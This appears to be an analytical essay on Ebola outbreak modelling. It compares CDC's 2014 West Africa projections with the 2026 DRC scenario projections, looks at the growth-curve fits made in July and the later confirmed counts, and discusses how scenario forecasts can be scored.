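CDC never presented 1.4 million as the most likely outcome. Meltzer and colleagues wrote that the higher projections would become very unlikely as control measures expanded, and CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) called the estimates "a warning and a call to action". When the agency published much lower estimates in January 2015, CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) said the earlier ones described what could happen "if nothing were done". It added that there had since been new treatment units, home care kits, safer burials and large changes in behaviour.

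The timing partly supports this defence. *Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone* (Camacho, Kucharski and colleagues, 2015) describes a steep rise in cases between August and November 2014, when patients outnumbered beds. More beds opened in December, and cases fell in many areas.

Akst quotes Aaron King, whose team had tested such models on simulated epidemics, as saying that the predictions were wrong "not only because of the successful intervention" but also because the forecasting methods were inappropriate. Meltzer and colleagues' model produced a single curve that did not allow for chance or for error in the growth rate. The only range they gave was between the corrected and uncorrected figures, and the outcome was far below both.

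The model also assumed that some control measures were already in place, so "nothing were done" isn't quite accurate. In Liberia, it started with 10% of patients in treatment units and another 8% in safer conditions at home. The projection of 1.4 million therefore depended on the response staying as it was and people not changing their behaviour for five months. People might well have become more careful without any new programme. If so, the projection would have been too high even if governments had done nothing more. *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia*, another model from that time, avoided this assumption by letting hospital use, infections among health workers and safe burials change over time.

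The projection's effect on the response is also uncertain. The report, published on 26 September, mentions recently announced commitments by the US government and international organisations to expand care. Its publication can't have caused those commitments, but it may have strengthened the case for carrying them out.

The same model was still useful for estimating the effect of delay. If the share of patients in treatment units rose to 70% in steps from 23 September, the epidemic would peak at 1,335 cases a day. Starting a month later would raise the peak to 4,178, and starting two months later would lead to 10,184 a day by 20 January, when the simulation ended.

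### The projections of June 2026

Mooring and colleagues improved on the 2014 method. They used a branching process that included chance, gave each run its own parameters, and reported probabilities for four levels of isolation instead of one curve.

The DRC had reported 10 confirmed and 223 suspected deaths by 24 May. Because the true number was unknown, the modellers ran the analysis three times, assuming 50, 100 or 200 deaths by that day. They accepted a simulation if it had at least the assumed number of deaths by 24 May and its first death came on or before 24 April. They continued until they had 500 accepted simulations for each assumed number. The published rule sets no upper limit on deaths and does not use the dates of any deaths after the first.

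From 24 May, the chosen share of patients went into isolation an average of two days after falling ill and infected nobody after that. The share stayed the same until 22 August. Runs stopped if they reached 5,000 deaths, which is one reason the results are in broad, open-ended categories. A run with a high fatality ratio could hit that limit before reaching 20,000 cases, so the percentages for 20,000 cases may be slightly too low.

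These are the results with 50 deaths. The second column is the median R0 of 2.51 multiplied by the share of patients not isolated. This calculation ignores infections in the days before isolation.

| Patients isolated | Approximate R from 24 May | Runs with at least 20,000 cases | Runs with at least 4,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 65% | 69% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 17% | 22% |
| 70% | 0.75 | 1% | 3% |

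At 95% isolation, every run stayed below 10,000 cases. At 70% isolation, 6% of runs still reached 10,000, although the median R was below 1. Most of these runs had a high R0. With an R0 of 4, for example, R would be about 1.2 even with 70% of patients isolated. Among runs with an R0 above the median, 20% reached 2,000 deaths at 70% isolation, while none of those with an R0 below the median did.

A larger outbreak in May made the same measures less effective. With 100 deaths, the chance of at least 20,000 cases at 20% isolation rose from 65% to 76%. With 200 deaths, 42% of runs reached 10,000 cases even at 70% isolation.

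News reports tended to omit parts of these results. In NPR's *CDC report* (2026), Jason Asher of CDC said that isolating only 20% of cases would lead to more than 20,000 cases, but did not mention the 65% probability. *Ebola outbreak in Central Africa could reach 20,000 cases* (Stobbe, 2026) described the scenarios as ranging from 10,000 cases to more than 20,000, although 94% of runs at 70% isolation stayed below 10,000. It also quoted CDC's incident manager, Satish Pillai, who more carefully called an outbreak of that scale "possible" without strong measures.

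### Where the R0 of 2.51 came from

The filter left the median R0 almost unchanged, because a slow outbreak that started early can reach the same number of deaths as a fast one that started late. It also did not narrow the middle half of values, which ran from about 2.26 to 2.75 in CDC's input assumptions and from 2.27 to 2.82 in the runs that passed the filter.

When the team raised the assumed deaths from 50 to 100 and then to 200, the median date of the first infection moved from 19 February to 8 February and then to 29 January. Each doubling of deaths moved the start back by 10 or 11 days, roughly the time such an outbreak takes to double. Estimating R0 with this filter would have required reliable totals for at least two dates, because the growth between them does not depend on when the outbreak began. Mooring and colleagues say that better data on changes over time are essential for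 this. They also report finding no evidence that R0 was unusually high, but a filter of this kind could hardly have produced any.

ECDC considered 2.51 relatively high and thought the projections might be too large as a result. It cited an estimate of 1.37 (95% interval 0.85 to 2.02) from the 2012 outbreak of the same virus, and epiforecasts' range of 1.29 to 3.06 for the current one. The difference matters a great deal over 90 days, which is about six serial intervals of 15 days. This is how the number of new cases per serial interval would change over that time:

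| Patients isolated | R0 of 2.51 | R0 of 1.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | × 66 | × 1.7 |
| 50% | × 3.9 | × 0.1 |
| 70% | × 0.2 | × 0.005 |

Isolating just over a quarter of patients would be enough to make the outbreak shrink at the lower R0, but it would take about 60% at the higher one.

An R0 as low as 1.37 is hard to reconcile with the size of the outbreak in May, though. Cases would double only every 33 days, so going from one case to 500 would take almost ten months, unless a few patients infected many people early on. The true value was probably between the two, but the May data aren't enough to determine where.

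The study lists five limits. The number of deaths and R0 were both uncertain, and the model left out immunity after infection, relapses after recovery, and changes in behaviour such as avoiding sick people. Mooring and colleagues expected immunity and relapses to matter little within three months. Changes in behaviour could matter much more, and leaving them out tends to make the projections too high. ECDC added that the method suits the early stages of an outbreak and may overestimate cases over longer periods.

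### The counts after June

WHO (2026) reported 4,665 confirmed cases by 12 August and a record 579 new ones in the week of 3 to 9 August. On 22 August, the last day of the projections, the count was 5,514, according to ESCMID. It passed 12,000 in late November (Xinhua, *Ebola cases surpass 12,000 in DR Congo as outbreak remains acute*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Confirmed deaths | New cases per day since the previous row | Source |
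|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August | 4,665 | 2,184 | – | WHO |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 | 81 | WHO |
| 7 September | 6,757 | 3,267 | 80 | WHO |
| 6 October | 8,728 | 4,205 | 68 | WHO |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 | 69 | WHO |
| 24 November | 12,021 | 5,904 | 58 | Xinhua |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 66 | WHO |

New cases stayed fairly level from August and then fell slightly, which suggests an R close to 1 if the authorities were finding a steady share of cases. None of the four scenarios produces this plateau at the median R0. Cases keep rising if 20% or 50% of patients are isolated, and fall if 70% or 95% are.

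Mooring and colleagues warned that the outbreak could become the second largest Ebola outbreak in history within three months if isolation was low. It did, with the confirmed count passing the 3,470 cases of the 2018–2020 outbreak before 12 August. But 3,470 is far below the study's lowest threshold of 10,000 cases, so passing it is little evidence that isolation was as low as 20%. In December, Xinhua's *Ebola outbreak tops 12,500 cases as response sees mixed progress* (2026) reported that the outbreak had 1.5 times as many cases as the West African epidemic at the same stage.

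### Which scenario happened?

It is tempting to compare 5,514 cases with the projections and conclude that isolation must have worked well. The model, however, counted everyone who was infected, while the official count includes only people with a positive test. The conclusion depends on how many cases are missing. These are the probabilities from the analysis with 50 deaths:

| True total on 22 August | Probability at 20% isolation | Probability at 70% isolation |
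|---|---|---|
| Below 10,000 | 15% | 94% |
| 10,000–19,999 | 20% | 5% |
| 20,000 or more | 65% | 1% |

The same reported count can support opposite conclusions about the level of isolation, depending on how complete it is. If the reports were nearly complete, the outcome was about six times as probable at 70% isolation as at 20%. But if the count included only 30% to 40% of infections, as Africa CDC warned in CGTN's *DR Congo Ebola cases top 5,200* (2026), the true total was between about 14,000 and 18,000, and that outcome was four times as probable at 20% isolation as at 70%.

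Deaths are a little more informative, because the true number is very unlikely to be below the confirmed one. *DRC Ebola outbreak update* (Herriman, 2026) gives 2,680 deaths by 23 August. At 70% isolation, only 10% of the runs that assumed 50 deaths in May reached 2,000 deaths by then, compared with 27% of the runs that assumed 100. The death count therefore seems to be evidence against the 70% scenario, though weaker evidence if there had been 100 deaths in May. The model also assumed an average fatality ratio of about 33%, while 48% of confirmed patients had died by August. If the true ratio was that high, fewer infections would have caused the same number of deaths.

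Even a complete count would not be enough to determine R0 and the share of patients isolated separately, because growth depends on both. An R of 1.5 could mean an R0 of 2.5 with 40% of patients isolated, an R0 of about 1.9 with 20% isolated, or an R0 of 1.5 with nobody isolated.

The published figures allow only a rough guess at the share of patients who were isolated. According to WHO, 452 of the 720 deaths in the three weeks before 17 November occurred in communities and 268 in treatment centres. If patients were equally likely to die in both places, about 37% of confirmed patients had been in treatment centres. If treatment halved the risk of death, the share was about 54%. But if confirmed cases were only 40% of all cases and the rest were not isolated, these shares drop to 15% and 22% of everyone infected.

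Those figures are for November, not the summer, and they don't show how soon after falling ill patients entered a treatment centre. Someone who enters after a week may already have infected several people, whereas the model's patients were isolated after two days on average. The real response expanded over months, while the simulated one changed completely on a single day. None of the four scenarios happened exactly as the team specified.

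### Growth curves fitted in July

A different set of projections turned out far too low. Modellers fitted curves to the confirmed counts up to 14 July, when there were 2,073 cases, and extended them by six months. These curves contain no isolation level or R0, so the slowdown in the past counts determines the projected counts. The Gompertz curve resembles the logistic curve but slows down more gradually.

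| Method | 14 August 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 2,535 | 2,623 | 2,624 (2,446–2,980) |
| Gompertz curve | 3,031 | 3,787 | 3,942 (3,519–4,668) |
| Constant 47.6 new cases a day | 3,502 | 6,361 | 10,839 |

The count was 4,665 on 12 August, above all three projections for 14 August. WHO had published that number before the modellers posted their results on 18 August. By 14 November the count had reached 11,376, passing the highest projection for January at least two months early.

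The Gompertz curve had fitted the past counts better than the other curves the modellers tried. But when they refitted it to earlier data four times and predicted the count for 14 July, every prediction was too low, by between 6% and 27%. This was a clear sign that the curve was levelling off too soon. The intervals did not account for that error, because they covered only the scatter around a curve the modellers assumed was right.

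Some of the later increase came from wider testing and from the merging of provincial databases in July. These changes can't explain the whole error, because the count kept rising by 58 to 81 cases a day from mid-August to early December. The constant rate of 47.6 was the most cautious of the three assumptions and did best, but it also depended on mid-July being typical of the following six months.

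A curve that fits the past well can therefore mislead as much as a scenario with a poorly chosen R0. The curve fitters had seven more weeks of data than Mooring and colleagues, but the data did not show whether the slowdown would last.

### Scoring a scenario projection

Later counts can test a scenario projection directly only if its assumption came true. Suppose health workers had isolated 70% of patients and the true total on 22 August had been 5,500. The projection that assumed 70% isolation put the probability of a total below 10,000 at 94%, for a log score of −0.06. The projection that assumed 20% isolation put it at 15%, for a log score of −1.90, but that score should not count against the model because the projection's assumption did not hold.

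Taken too far, this rule protects every projection from criticism. Control measures nearly always change in some way, so a modeller could blame any error on the change, but there are better ways to check a projection.

One way to check a projection is to rerun the model with the measures that health workers actually carried out and compare the result with what happened. R0 and the other inputs must stay at their original values, or the modeller could adjust them until the model fitted. For the 2026 projections, this would require records of how many patients were isolated and how soon, plus an estimate of undetected cases.

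The first weeks are easier to score because all four scenarios should give nearly the same numbers until early June. Infections take about two weeks to reach the reported count, so isolation that began on 24 May could have had little effect on it before then. A forecaster could publish this common forecast and score it without knowing which scenario was coming true. A close match with later counts would support the starting number and the growth rate, but not the assumed effect of isolation.

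Modellers could test the effect of early isolation on R by comparing health zones. If the model is right, R should be lower where more patients are isolated early. The comparison would be complicated, because zones with good isolation may also be safer or have better surveillance, but it would test the part of the model that matters most for the decision.

Agreement with later counts is less convincing when the outcome only has to fall somewhere within a set of scenarios, because with enough different scenarios, at least one is likely to come close. Breiman, Njenga and colleagues (2024) projected the 2022 Ugandan outbreak of Sudan virus, another cause of Ebola disease, under several scenarios and report that the projections agreed with the cases and deaths that followed. Such agreement is much stronger evidence if the modellers said beforehand which scenario they expected.

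Forecasters could also give each scenario a probability. Mooring and colleagues did not, but if all four levels of isolation had been equally likely, the overall chance of at least 20,000 cases would have been (65 + 17 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4, or about 21%, much lower than the 65% for the worst scenario. Anyone with a good estimate of the true total could score that forecast.

Even this forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose officials would isolate 20% of patients without a warning, and a warning would give them an 80% chance of raising that to 70%. If the probability of 20,000 cases is 65% at 20% isolation and 1% at 70%, the warning lowers it from 65% to about 14% (0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 1%). The accurate forecast after the warning is therefore 14%, but officials who saw only that number might do less, which would make it too low. Publishing both numbers and explaining the difference avoids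 this problem. If the large outbreak then does not occur, that alone is not evidence against the 65%, which assumed no warning.

The difference between scenarios can matter more than either total when choosing between measures. Checchi (2026), in *Simulation of SDB's effect on Ebola Bundibugyo*, compares outbreaks with and without safe burials in an average health zone and calls the results illustrative projections, not predictions. Such comparisons can be more reliable than the totals. In the simple calculation for isolation, raising the share of patients isolated from 20% to 50% reduces new cases after six serial intervals by a factor of about 17, whether R0 is 2.51 or 1.37. But the number of cases prevented still depends on R0, as does whether isolating 50% is enough to end the outbreak.
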